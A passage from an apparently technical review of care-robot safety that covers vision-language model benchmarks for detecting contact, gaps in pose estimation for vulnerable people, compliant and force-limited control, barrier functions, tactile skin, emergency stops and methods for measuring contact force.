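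The team cut 450 clips for each of two tasks. Each clip is a set of still images from three moments. In the contact task, the model decides whether the robot is safe, touching its surroundings or touching the person. In the warning task, it predicts which kind of contact, if any, is about to happen. When the robot is about to hit a person, the images were taken 0.17 to 0.67 s before the touch. In each task, each of the three answers is correct for 150 clips, so random guessing scores about 33%. The safe clips include near misses in which the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person.

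Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics. They tried nine image formats: ordinary colour images, four kinds of depth image, and colour images paired with each of the four. The depth images used depth from the simulator or from software that estimates it, shown in grey or colour-coded. One human expert labelled the same clips without seeing the answers.

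The table gives macro-F1 for colour images. "Two cameras" means one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. "Four cameras" adds two views from outside.

| | Contact task, two cameras | Contact task, four cameras | Warning task, two cameras | Warning task, four cameras | Near misses that set off an alarm, four cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9% | 56.2% | 41.1% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
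| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8% | 51.2% | 48.0% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6% | 46.3% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 58.3% | 74.1% | 59.9% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

The best score by any model in any format was 56%, in the contact task, compared with 74% for the expert. In the warning task, the best was 51%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with colour-coded depth. Scores like these are uncertain by about five points either way.

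When the robot was touching a person, the models' average accuracy was 0.39, so they gave the wrong answer in about six clips out of ten. When it was touching a wall or furniture, their accuracy fell to 0.21, which is worse than guessing. This matters at a bedside, where a robot that is unaware it is pushing a bed rail or table can trap a hand it has not detected.

### What went wrong

Some of the models' written explanations show how they reached a wrong answer. In one clip, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model dismissed it on the grounds that the robot's body extends behind the gripper. In other clips, a model described a doorway as extremely close but did not classify it as contact without visible overlap or deformation, which the cameras could not have shown. The models made the opposite error with people, counting a person who looked large in the picture as a collision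 even when that person was standing still outside the robot's path. In about half of the mistakes on upcoming collisions with furniture, the models predicted a collision with the person instead.

Depth images did not reliably settle these cases, although they should have settled many of them. GPT-5.5's score in the contact task fell from 50.9% with colour images to 38.3% with depth alone, and giving it both produced 51.4%, about the same as colour alone. A depth image records each surface's distance from the camera, but contact depends on its distance from the robot's body, most of which the arm camera cannot see. To judge contact from depth, a model needs the robot's shape, the camera's position on it and a threshold for what counts as touching. The prompt described the robot's size and the camera's position only roughly, in words, and the models received no joint angles or other data on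 the robot's posture.

The depth images are also coarse for care work. TouchSafeBench stores depth in 255 steps over 10 m, so neighbouring steps are almost 4 cm apart. Even a system that read these images perfectly could not reliably detect the 3 cm error that makes a stiff robot press with 30 N.

Extra cameras helped GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly in recognising contact between the robot and a person. A view from across the room can show whether there is a gap between them when the robot's own body hides it. Gemini Robotics-ER did not improve with the extra colour images, and its small drop is within the margin of error. Wang and colleagues suggest that models have to learn to combine views. The type of image seems to matter too, because Gemini Robotics-ER gained 11 points when the extra cameras supplied colour-coded depth.

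A map of the room from above, with the paths of the robot and the person drawn on it, cut false alarms the most. With the map, Gemini Robotics-ER raised an alarm at only 6% of near misses. But its score in the contact task dropped to 24%, because two dots on a floor plan cannot show whether an arm is touching a shoulder. A tester who looked only at false alarms would have picked the version that did poorly on contact.

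### How far the results carry over

Simulated images might be unusually hard to read, so Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test with GPT-5.5 on real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people. Motion capture supplied the true distances. The recordings contained no contact, and the model only had to decide whether the robot was within 1 m of the person. Its accuracy was 52%, which is chance level, and it raised an alarm at 10 of 12 near misses. It did better, at 66%, when it had to predict an approach from frames half a second apart.

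GPT-5.5 failed because it misjudged distances. In 49 of 50 clips, it applied the rule correctly to its own distance estimates, but those estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with the true distances, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In six of the 20 frames where the robot was more than 2 m away, the model put it closer than 1 m.

TouchSafeBench has limits as a guide to care. Its human reference is one expert, who saw all the two-camera clips before the four-camera ones and may have improved with practice. Three still images carry less information than video. In the contact task, 22 of the 150 clips of contact with the surroundings also show contact with the person, so two answers are defensible. Most importantly, nobody in the benchmark is lying in bed or receiving care, and any touch counts as a collision. A care robot is supposed to touch people, so its monitor has to distinguish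 a hand on the forearm from an elbow on the stomach. TouchSafeBench doesn't test that, and it is probably harder than what the benchmark does test.

The expert's score is not an upper limit on what a robot could achieve. With two cameras, the expert recognised contact with the surroundings about as badly as the models did, because neither camera covered the robot's whole body. A better-placed camera or a touch sensor might fix that, but a better model would not.

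### Where newer models stand

Google has since released a successor to the robotics model, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes as a step change in video understanding. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new VLA in November and listed safety among its improvements. There appear to be no published TouchSafeBench scores for either model or for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. Other spatial tests cover the latest general-purpose models and show a large improvement but one persistent gap.

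General models have improved at judging how things are arranged. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 55 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0 on spatial reasoning in flat images, level with people at 95.8, and 89.6 against 94.1 on questions about three dimensions and multiple views. It did less well at measuring. Its error was about 1.4 times that of a specialist program in estimating depth, and 2.3 times in reconstructing a scene in three dimensions. It also located human joints less accurately than specialist software, scoring 75.2 against 83.6, though the next-best general model scored only 52.5.

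*FlowBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests foresight by showing a model a picture, describing how an object will move and asking about the result. On photographs of tabletops, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.9% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 88.9% and people 77.2%. In simulated homes, GPT-6 Astra fell to 60.2% and people to 64.2%. GPT-6 Astra did worst on questions about distances, such as picking the three closest objects (23.3%), but people found that nearly as hard (25.0%). When asked whether the object would end up touching a wall, it scored 77.8% against 90.9% for people. The human scores in simulation come from only 120 answers in total. The photographs came with a known length as a scale, and the benchmark leaves out cases too close to call, which in care are the ones that decide whether a hand touches skin.

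The same gap appears in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), where models recovered the relative layout better than the true measurements in all 54 combinations of model and scene type. The difference was largest for tabletop scenes, which are about the scale at which a robot washes an arm. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 59.5. *Metric-Bench* (2026) found that VLMs estimate depth fairly well but do poorly on the distance between two objects, and the space between a hand and an arm is a distance of that kind.

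A robot could also touch the wrong limb if it confuses the patient's left with the left of the picture. "Left forearm" means the patient's left, which is on the right of the picture when the patient faces the camera. In *SpaceCast-Bench* (2026), models did worst when they had to judge directions from an object's point of view. The best model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0% on the benchmark, while people scored 87.2%.

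The 56% from TouchSafeBench is probably out of date for the best available models, and nobody has published a newer figure. The newest models should do better at recognising that a robot is heading for someone, but no published result shows that they can measure the last few centimetres before contact.

### The people whom cameras locate worst

Most training images show adults standing or walking. The evidence on everyone else comes from detectors, which find people in a picture, and pose estimators, which mark their joints.

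Pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images and found a miss rate 20.14% higher for children on average. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had found the same bias in all 24 of the best methods it compared. It suggested that this was because children are rarer in the training images, and because they are smaller and move in more varied ways. A child on a hospital bed is closer to the camera than one across a street, so the gap may be a different size for care robots, but the shortage of training images of children still applies.

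Infants are hard for pose estimators because of the shape of their bodies. *The Blind Spot in 2D Infants' Pose Estimation* (2026) points to their short limbs, large heads and habit of folding their legs over their chests, all uncommon in images of adults. In *Automatic infant 2D pose estimation from videos* (2024), a pose estimator's average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100, was about 40 points lower on infants than on the usual adult images. *Comparison of marker-less 2D image-based methods for infant pose estimation* (2024) found the largest errors at the hips, where human annotators also disagreed most. The average error of MediaPipe, a widely used free program, was never below 10 pixels, even for the eyes and nose. If a 60 cm baby is 600 pixels long in the image, 10 pixels is 1 cm, not counting any error in depth.

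Training on infants helps a great deal. *A Spatio-temporal Attention-based Model for Infant Movement Assessment from Videos* (2021) describes a model tuned on babies that found 94% of the joints, with a typical error of 2% of the size of the box around the infant, or 1.2 cm for a 60 cm box. The model still missed about one joint in seventeen, but anyone lifting a newborn has to know where the head is every time.

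Wheelchair users pose a different problem because the chair and the seated posture hide parts of the body. *SAFER-Activities* (2026) tested several popular pose estimators on images of people in wheelchairs and found that the knees, ankles and head were the hardest to locate. A robot helping someone to stand would need to locate the knees precisely. *WheelPose* (2024) addresses the shortage of images of wheelchair users by generating synthetic ones for training.

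Blankets hide even more of the body. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, found that pedestrian detectors perform worse when the lower body is hidden than when the upper body or head is, and a blanket usually covers the legs first. According to Yazıcı, Colantonio and Ekenel (2024), in *In-Bed Pose Estimation*, researchers have tried to detect the body under covers by adding infrared cameras, depth cameras and pressure-sensing mats to ordinary colour images. *Multimodal In-bed Pose and Shape Estimation under the Blankets* (2020) combined all four and cut the error considerably. But under thick covers with the arms drawn in, the colour and infrared images gave no useful information, the mat gave misleading readings, and the system put the arms in the wrong place. *BlanketGen2-Fit3D* (2025) instead adds synthetic blankets to training images.

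These are largely the people who can tolerate the least force, so a vision system with a good average score on adults may make its largest errors on the people for whom the permitted error is smallest.

### What a tester should require

Rearranging the spring formula gives the largest permitted error as F / K, where F is now the force limit. The table uses the discounted limits and assumes that the skin is rigid and the person keeps still.

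| | Robot stiffness 1,000 N/m | Robot stiffness 300 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Arm (35 N) | 3.5 cm | 11.7 cm |
| Abdomen (21 N) | 2.1 cm | 7 cm |

If the person can move 2 cm towards the hand before the robot next measures their position, the margin for a stiff robot at the abdomen shrinks to 1 mm. A tester should compare these figures with the system's worst errors, such as the largest in every hundred measurements, rather than its average error. Those errors have to be measured with the actual camera in its actual position, for each group of people the robot will serve, and with the blankets and wheelchairs they use.

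Tests of a monitor that raises alarms should report the share of contacts it catches separately, alongside the score of a monitor that always answers "safe". If a monitor misses none of n contacts, we can be 95% confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. A perfect result on 150 contact clips is therefore compatible with missing one contact in 50, and showing a miss rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 contact clips without a miss. Testers should also run each clip several times, because GPT-5.5 gave different answers to about one clip in ten when Wang and colleagues repeated the same question.

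False alarms need their own limit, because staff would soon switch off a monitor that stops the robot unnecessarily too often. If a robot makes 40 close passes a day, it would stop unnecessarily about nine times at the human expert's false-alarm rate of 22%, and about thirty times at GPT-5.5's rate of 74%.

A warning counts only if it arrives before T_required, with timing measured on the hardware that will run in the care home. A model that classifies the present scene well may still warn too late. Among the three models that Farooq and colleagues tested, the weakest classifier gave better early warnings in several set-ups.

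The monitor should also have to show where the person is. Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, found that models which rated the danger correctly were no better at locating the person in the picture, so a correct rating may be based on the wrong evidence. The monitor must also be allowed to answer "I cannot see", and that answer must make the robot wait or look again. In the real recordings, GPT-5.5 predicted a near-collision in 8 of 13 clips where the robot stayed far away, often when the robot was out of the picture.

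### Sharing the duty

Engineers who build such systems can fairly reply that no sensible design would leave safety to a VLM alone, because the model can use better tools for measurement. *Seeing Is Not Measuring* (Grange and Glantz, 2026) connected a small VLM to an object detector, a depth estimator and geometric formulas. Its score for absolute distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.46 to 0.74, and its accuracy on relative direction rose from 25.9% to 73.4%. *DepthEvidence* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead built measurement into the model, which attaches depth values to each object it names, and reports better answers to questions about distance. That fits the diagnosis from TouchSafeBench, where the models had depth images but no link from them to the robot's body.

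The VLM can then do what it is good at, such as noticing that the lump under the blanket is a foot or that a drip line crosses the bed. In *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour showed several models 100 pictures and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how much damage a collision would do. The ratings were plausible for everyday objects but varied between models. A robot could use such ratings to keep further away from a glass than from a cushion. Touch sensors and controllers that limit the force after a wrong estimate can handle much of the remaining risk, and benchmarks that score the robot's movements can show whether the whole system works.

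This reply is right about the design, but the sensors and software it relies on still have to be shown to work. When Grange and Glantz swapped in perfect object positions, the VLM's handling of the tools accounted for a loss of only 0.03 points, so most of the remaining error came from the detector. Detectors and pose estimators are the software that does worst with infants, wheelchair users and people under blankets. A VLM and a depth camera pointed at the same thick duvet will probably both be wrong, and their agreement would then make the robot more confident when it should be less. To count as a second safeguard, a sensor has to fail for different reasons from the first. A pressure mat or a touch-sensitive skin meets that condition better than another camera, although a touch sensor can detect a contact only once it has begun.

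## Designing the robot so that a perception error does not injure

Detectors and pose estimators will sometimes get the position of a person's limb wrong, so the rest of the robot must keep any resulting contact harmless. Designers start with the weight of the robot's arm, long before anyone writes control software, and finish with how the robot responds when someone presses the stop button.

### Light and padded arms

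A light, padded arm softens a collision whatever the cause, even if the camera missed the person. For a forearm on a firm surface, with a tissue stiffness of 40 N/mm and the discounted limit of 35 N, the speed formula means a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg can move at up to 0.06 m/s. Cutting the mass to 2.5 kg raises that to 0.11 m/s. Adding a pad with a stiffness of 10 N/mm to the 10 kg robot instead raises it to 0.12 m/s, provided the pad is thick enough not to compress fully.

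Padding does little to reduce the force of a sustained push. With the same pad, the force that a stiff robot applies after a 3 cm depth error falls only from 30 N to 27 N. A light arm also loses its advantage when it carries someone, because the person adds to the moving mass. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that a robot that looks soft can still load a body harmfully through speed, weight, a narrow edge or energy stored in its springy parts.

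### Compliant control

Impedance control makes the motors imitate a spring and a damper. In each cycle, the controller does four things:

1. It reads the joint angles and works out where the hand is.
2. It compares this with the commanded point, which gives a distance x.
3. It calculates a force F = K × x − D × v, which is the spring push minus a damping term that grows with the hand's speed v and stops the hand bouncing.
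4. It converts that force into a torque for each joint and adds the torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) ran a loop of this kind 1,000 times a second, while new target positions arrived only 30 times a second. An arm controlled this way yields as soon as something blocks it, without waiting for the camera. It doesn't need a force sensor, because how hard it pushes depends on its distance from the target position.

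Compliance can handle depth errors of a few centimetres, but the force grows with the error. At 300 N/m, a 15 cm error produces 45 N. A designer can cap the force by limiting how far the commanded point may get ahead of the hand. At 1,000 N/m, a limit of 3.5 cm keeps the spring force to 35 N. Compliance also makes the arm less accurate. If a wet sponge drags on the hand with 5 N, the hand lags by 0.5 cm at 1,000 N/m and by 1.7 cm at 300 N/m. Nor does compliance protect against contact with the wrong body part, since a push that a forearm tolerates may land on the throat.

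Engineers can often prove that a compliant controller is passive, meaning that it cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. Pagliarani and colleagues note that such guarantees usually concern stability, passivity or energy, not an injury threshold. A passive object can still injure someone, as a heavy sandbag lying on their chest can.

### Force limits

Admittance control runs the calculation in reverse. A sensor measures the push F, and the controller works out how the hand should move in response from

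M × a + D × v + K × x = F

where a is the hand's acceleration and M a virtual mass that the designer chooses. This suits stiff, geared arms that barely give way on their own.

A robot that washes skin can combine this with a target force and an upper limit. It approaches slowly until the sensor registers contact, then adjusts how hard it presses to hold the target force, as RABBIT does, while following its planned path along the skin. If the target is 5 N, it moves in when the reading is lower and out when it is higher. When the force passes the limit, the controller blocks any movement further into the body. *Contact Harness* (2026) applies this last step to a robot directed by a VLM, keeping the part of each command that runs along the surface and discarding the part that runs into it.

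Force control copes with a depth error of any size, because the hand finds the skin by touch, but it can fail in other ways. If the person has moved their arm away, the hand keeps advancing until something else, possibly the stomach, pushes back with 5 N, so the robot also needs a limit on how far the hand may advance. If the software's estimate of the skin's tilt is wrong, part of the push becomes a sideways drag. A force sensor at the wrist cannot detect contact behind it, such as the robot's elbow resting on the person.

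The force limit must also act quickly, because a stiff hand moving at 0.07 m/s into that pinned forearm raises the force by 2,800 N every second, or 28 N in a hundredth of a second. A limit that depends on a large model updating a few times a second would act much too late. In *Enabling human–robot teaming through haptic feedback*, Jafari, Zafar and Sanfilippo (2026) found that guidance on force limits is less explicit for sustained physical contact, such as holding someone, than for brief, accidental contact.

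### Touch-sensing skin

Touch-sensitive skin over the robot's whole arm can detect its elbow pressing on a person's stomach, even when the camera has misjudged where the stomach is. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) designed *CushSense*, a stretchable fabric skin for care robots that costs about US$7 per sensing cell. Its relative error was 0.58%, and its accuracy fell by 0.054% after 1,000 contacts. *Toward Geometry-Scalable Whole-Body Touch for Humanoids* (2026) describes a printed skin that located touches to within 6 mm on average. That is much more precise than a bedside camera, although the skin was tested at 18 positions on a curved prototype, not on a working robot arm.

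The hexagonal skin cells in *TWINS* (2026), with 15 mm sides, sense proximity as well as pressure, so a robot could use them to slow down over the last few centimetres. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) cautions that proximity sensors often have coarse resolution and that lighting or shiny surfaces can disturb them. *Uni-VLaT* (2026) tested a humanoid with a fabric skin on tasks that included hugging a person. Its software suppresses small readings to remove noise, which can also remove very light touches.

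Few robots have such skin. According to *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), touch sensing on the arms and trunk is much less mature than on the hands. *SixthSense* (2026) estimates contacts over a humanoid's whole body without touch sensors, using the robot's own joint and motion data.

The robot's tactile skin detects where on the robot contact occurs, but the camera is still needed to determine where on the person it occurs. If the pose estimate is wrong, the robot measures the force correctly but compares it with the limit for the wrong part of the body.

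### Several contacts at once

A robot arm that reaches across someone in bed to wipe their upper arm may rest on the stomach and the shoulder at the same time, and easing off one can mean pressing harder on the other. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) handles this by giving each body part in contact a comfort threshold, then ranking the goals of staying under those thresholds and following the planned path. The controller carries out the top-ranked goal fully and pursues the others only as far as the remaining freedom of movement allows.

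The thresholds combine a survey with published pain limits:

comfort threshold = 0.7 × pain limit × sensitivity ratio

The team asked 98 people aged 32 to 77, many with disabilities or limited mobility, where on the body they would accept a robot's touch. The sensitivity ratio is how often they chose a body part, divided by how often they chose the most popular one. A part chosen half as often as the favourite, with a pain limit of 100 N, gets a threshold of 35 N. This is a sensible way to start gently where people dislike being touched, but willingness to be touched doesn't show how much force someone can tolerate, since they may happily offer an arm with very fragile skin.

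If the person then says something like "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the threshold for the stomach and retreats to a safe position. It tries out new rankings in a simulated copy of the scene, which spares the person repeated trial contacts, and resumes with the one that worked. In simulated bed baths with seven body regions, three types of user and four paths, this method produced significantly fewer threshold violations than a fixed ranking or one that reacted to the worst violation.

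Seven of eight volunteers in a real bed-bathing trial also preferred it to the reactive version, although none of them had visible mobility limitations. In a separate test, ten of eleven people preferred describing their discomfort to naming a change in newtons. People who cannot speak or feel could not do either. PrioriTouch also needs the camera to identify which body part each contact is on, and if the camera gets this wrong, PrioriTouch adjusts the wrong threshold.

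### Speed and distance rules

Designers also limit how fast a robot may approach. A control barrier function does this with a quantity h that is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. E2-CARE, the system Wu and colleagues built at Cornell, has a rule for cutting food near a person that keeps the robot at least 10 cm away:

h = distance to the person − 0.10 m

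The controller accepts only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. On the right, α is zero when h is zero and increases with h. In the simplest case, α(h) = γ × h. If γ is 2 per second, a hand 30 cm away has a margin of 20 cm and may approach at up to 0.4 m/s. At 15 cm it may approach at up to 0.1 m/s, and at 10 cm it must stay still or retreat. A margin that starts positive can therefore never become negative. When a planned command breaks the rule, the software replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies it.

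E2-CARE separates hard rules from soft preferences. Engineers fix the hard rules in advance, including the distance to keep from people and the joint limits. A language model proposes the soft preferences from a description of the room, the task and the person's wishes, such as not blocking the view of the television. The software may break a soft preference when it has to, but each violation adds a penalty to the sum it minimises.

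Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. The table gives the average share of time steps in which one robot arm, a Kinova Gen3, met every constraint.

| Scenario | E2-CARE | E2-CARE with perfect perception | Same skills without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, person watching television | 96.1% | 100.0% | 34.8% |
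| Feeding at a shared meal | 90.0% | 95.2% | 35.8% |
| Cooking near the person | 92.0% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Cooking with a carer present | 82.8% | 89.1% | 30.7% |
| Washing in a bathtub chair | 75.2% | 83.1% | 33.6% |
| Washing in bed | 65.9% | 73.5% | 41.6% |
| Combing hair, person watching television | 87.0% | 96.6% | 38.4% |
| Combing hair, person talking to a carer | 85.3% | 95.7% | 33.3% |

The constraints clearly help. Wu and colleagues report that the system scored 82.8% to 96.1%, but that range leaves out both washing scenarios, which involve the most contact and scored lowest. This was true even with perfect perception, so better cameras would close only part of the gap. The measure also combines hard and soft rules, so a violation could be a blocked television or an arm too close to a face. The robot finished about 95% of tasks without a collision.

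The language model also makes errors. Even with a perfect description of the scene, it missed 5% to 11% of the constraints that human annotators had listed, depending on the task.

The user studies were small, with five people aged 20 to 26 rating the robot on a seven-point scale in each scenario. At a shared meal, the full system scored significantly higher than the version without constraints on perceived safety, appropriate behaviour and satisfaction, and this held for both robot arms the team tried. In the cooking scenario, the team left out the unconstrained version because the robot was holding a knife, so those ratings have no comparison. The studies did not test washing, and the ratings measure how safe people felt, not how close the robot came to them.

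### When the estimated distance is wrong

Suppose the camera places a person's arm 12 cm farther away than it is, and γ is again 2 per second.

| True distance | Distance the software uses | Permitted approach speed | Permitted speed if the camera were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cm | 42 cm | 0.64 m/s | 0.40 m/s |
| 10 cm | 22 cm | 0.24 m/s | 0 |
| 0 cm (touching) | 12 cm | 0.04 m/s | The hand never gets here |

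The robot is touching the arm, but the software still calculates a margin of 2 cm. The skin stops the robot's hand from advancing, so the calculated distance stays at 12 cm and the rule keeps permitting movement. If the commanded point keeps advancing at 0.04 m/s, the force from a robot with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m rises by 40 N every second. The controller follows its rule throughout, but the mathematical guarantee holds only for the estimated state. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the safety of the whole system depends on accurate perception. On their real robots, a separate force threshold triggers an emergency stop, which would have to prevent the injury here.

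A 3 cm error would be harmless under the same rule, since the hand would still stop 7 cm from the arm. Adding the largest expected error to the margin protects against larger errors, but a robot that has to stay 22 cm away cannot feed or wash anyone.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that most ways of making barrier functions more robust still assume that the controller has the true state. Rober, Jia and How (2026) tested a barrier function that learns to allow for errors in the state estimate in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*. They walked a four-legged robot past two obstacles after shifting its position estimate by 15 cm, on top of a natural drift of up to 18% of the distance travelled. The robot avoided a collision in seven of ten runs with a standard barrier function and in all ten with the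 learned one. Ten runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 30% for the learned version.

The correction also needs an upper bound on the error. A designer can measure this bound for a visible obstacle, but hardly for arms under a thick duvet. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) addresses a similar case, in which a controller receives images unlike those its vision model was trained on.

### Rules that allow contact

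A robot cannot wash someone without touching them, so some designers limit the contact instead of preventing it. *Contact-Aware Safety in Soft Robots Using High-Order Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2025) defines the barrier function h from the difference between a force limit and the force that a contact model predicts. An error in the body's estimated position therefore causes an error in the predicted force, which goes uncorrected unless a sensor checks it. A dressing robot from MIT also allows harmless contact, according to Inverse's *A new robot aims to safely dress people with limited mobility*.

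Zanella, Roozing and Califano limit only the robot's kinetic energy towards the expected contact, so it could still pull back quickly. With a limit of 0.05 J, their arm reached 0.56 m/s, compared with 0.14 m/s when the same limit covered all its movement. By ISO's spring model, a robot with 0.05 J would press on a pinned forearm with up to 63 N, and keeping the force under 35 N would require a limit of about 0.015 J.

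In their contact test, the filter cut the peak force on a soft object from 13.4 N to 10.3 N with an approach-energy budget of 0.25 J. The hand still pushed with a steady force of about 9 N, with or without the filter, because limiting approach energy has no effect once the hand has stopped moving. The filter must also be given the direction of contact in advance. When the team protected a sideways direction during a forward reach, the arm moved at 0.57 m/s, close to its unfiltered 0.61 m/s. If a camera put the person on the wrong side, the filter would therefore barely slow the arm.

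### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Most safety systems ultimately stop the robot. *Physical AI* (2026) summarises the three stop categories in the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 halts the robot under control and then cuts the power, and category 2 halts it with the power still on. Designers cannot always choose freely among them. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* found that the stops on real robots did not match the standard exactly and that a protective skin could trigger only some of them.

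Stopping prevents injury from many perception errors when the robot is near a person but not holding them. During a lift, stopping can itself cause an injury, so a false alarm that would only waste time during a wash creates an emergency. Cutting the power may let the person sink or leave them hanging, depending on the brakes. Holding still with the power on is better, but only for a while, because the robot's arms press on the skin. If two padded forearms support a 60 kg adult over 600 cm², the skin bears about 1 N/cm², more than twice the pressure usually said to close its smallest blood vessels.

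If a robot traps a person's limb against a bed rail, stopping the robot can keep the limb squeezed. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (2023) describes a remotely operated robot with two stops. The software stop holds the arms in position but lets staff move them by hand while pressing a button. The hardware stop cuts the power and mechanical brakes lock every joint, which makes it worse for freeing a trapped limb. A care robot needs a way to back away along the path it came by, and carers need a way to push it aside when it cannot back away.

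*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines a legged robot's safe state after a stop as balanced standing, not a collapse without power.

*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for supervising autonomous robots, treats withdrawing a robot's permission to act and physically halting it as separate decisions. A robot in difficulty would slow down, continue to a safe intermediate position, such as lowering the patient onto a support, and ask a qualified person to take over. It would stop only if nobody came in time. Nobody has tested the scheme. Breaching a force limit may still cut the robot's power immediately, whatever it is doing, and a robot might breach that limit while a patient is slipping.

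People also need to be able to stop the robot themselves. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists failures that could make a robot miss a patient's request to stop, such as poor speech recognition. It recommends several ways to stop the robot, at least one of them safety-rated and independent of the screen. If the robot is lifting someone, a stop request should probably make it put the person down.

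### Learned policies and guaranteed limits

Engineers disagree about how much of this a robot should learn from data. Supporters of learning argue that people tense up, flinch and shift their weight in ways nobody can write down in advance, so a controller based on a fixed model of the body will be wrong about many of these movements. Clinicians correct for them as they work, as Lakshmipathy and colleagues recorded in 128 captures of people being washed. A learned policy has also lifted a mannequin out of bed.

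Those who prefer model-based control answer that they can state in advance what the robot will not do, whereas tests of a learned policy only sample its behaviour. There is too little care data for learning to fill the gap. He and colleagues add that strong scores on general handling tasks do not imply safe, sustained contact with a soft body. But the guarantees of model-based control hold only for the estimated position and the assumed stiffness, and E2-CARE gets both its view of the person and its soft preferences from learned models. In practice, the two camps disagree about which decisions a learned model may make.

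One response is to give VLAs a sense of touch. Xiao and Jiao (2026) argue in *Tactile-Force Alignment in Vision-Language-Action Models for Force-aware Manipulation* that models relying mainly on images lack the physical understanding needed for tasks that require precise force. They collected more than 10 million touch readings paired with measured forces, and their model clearly outperformed one that used vision alone. *FR-VLA* (2026) adds a mechanism that decides when force readings should influence the next action. Among VLAs that include force in their output, *Opt2VLA* (2026) predicts the contact force a task requires, and *CompVLA* (2026) predicts how stiff the arm should be.

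CompVLA needs no force sensor after training, and *FD-VLA* (2026) infers force from images and the robot's own state. Leaving out the sensor saves money on a factory arm, but a care robot then loses the independent check on the camera that a touch sensor provides.

Systems that combine the two approaches usually let a learned model propose an action and a separate controller decide what the robot does. In *PaCo-VLA*, Cao, Li and You (2026) use a VLA to suggest the target and the stiffness, and a fast "shield" to check each suggestion before the arm acts on it. When the suggestions were deliberately bad, there were no passivity violations in 1,000 samples with the shield, compared with 50.5% without it. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, the combination succeeded 31.8% of the time and the best conventional controller 26.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The combination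 had no passivity violations in these attempts, but it exceeded its force or torque limits in 4.7% of them, while a conventional controller with simple rules never did.

Such a shield suits a care robot if it enforces force limits directly and has its own touch sensors, but it shouldn't have to correct the policy constantly. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter acting only at the boundary may intervene abruptly, or find no safe command left, when the planner keeps generating unsafe movements. A sudden correction is itself a hazard near a frail person, so developers need to train the policy to stay within the shield's limits.

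## Measuring contact force as well as task success

Even a carefully trained and shielded policy has to be tested for how hard the robot presses. Most robot tests do not measure this. They report task success, the share of trials in which the robot finished the instructed action, so a robot that scrubs a forearm with 80 N scores the same as one that uses 8 N. Safety-gated success counts a trial only if the robot finished the action on the right body part and kept its peak force under a set limit, called a gate.

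### Measuring a push on the bench

On a test bench, an instrument takes the person's place. It usually combines a force sensor, a pressure-mapping film and a springy element in front that mimics flesh. ISO's *Test methods for measuring forces and pressures in human-robot contacts* (2023) is the published method for using such instruments. It covers pinching, crushing and impacts, and describes how to calibrate and mount the device, run the robot into it and write a standard report. ISO wrote it to help people apply the force limits in ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218.

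A device bolted to a rigid frame suits a pinch, where the body part cannot move away either. In an impact it reads too high, because a real arm would swing back. ISO's method therefore offers a device whose measuring unit can move, or a fixed device with a conversion afterwards. The spring model behind ISO's speed limits gives an idea of the correction:

F_free = F_fixed × √(m / m_robot)

Here m is the reduced mass of the robot and body part. For a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg, a reading of 100 N on a fixed device corresponds to about 89 N on an abdomen that can move back, but only 41 N on a free forearm. For someone lying on a firm surface, the tester should use the full 100 N.

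The sensors have their own errors. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) lists a maximum error of about 2% for the force sensors and up to 10% for the pressure film used in the Magdeburg pain experiments. The film also left blind spots where it bent over the edges of the metal block. The team filled these with estimates, then scaled the whole pressure map so that its total matched the force sensor's reading. The film is thus best for locating where pressure concentrates, and the force sensor for measuring the total force.

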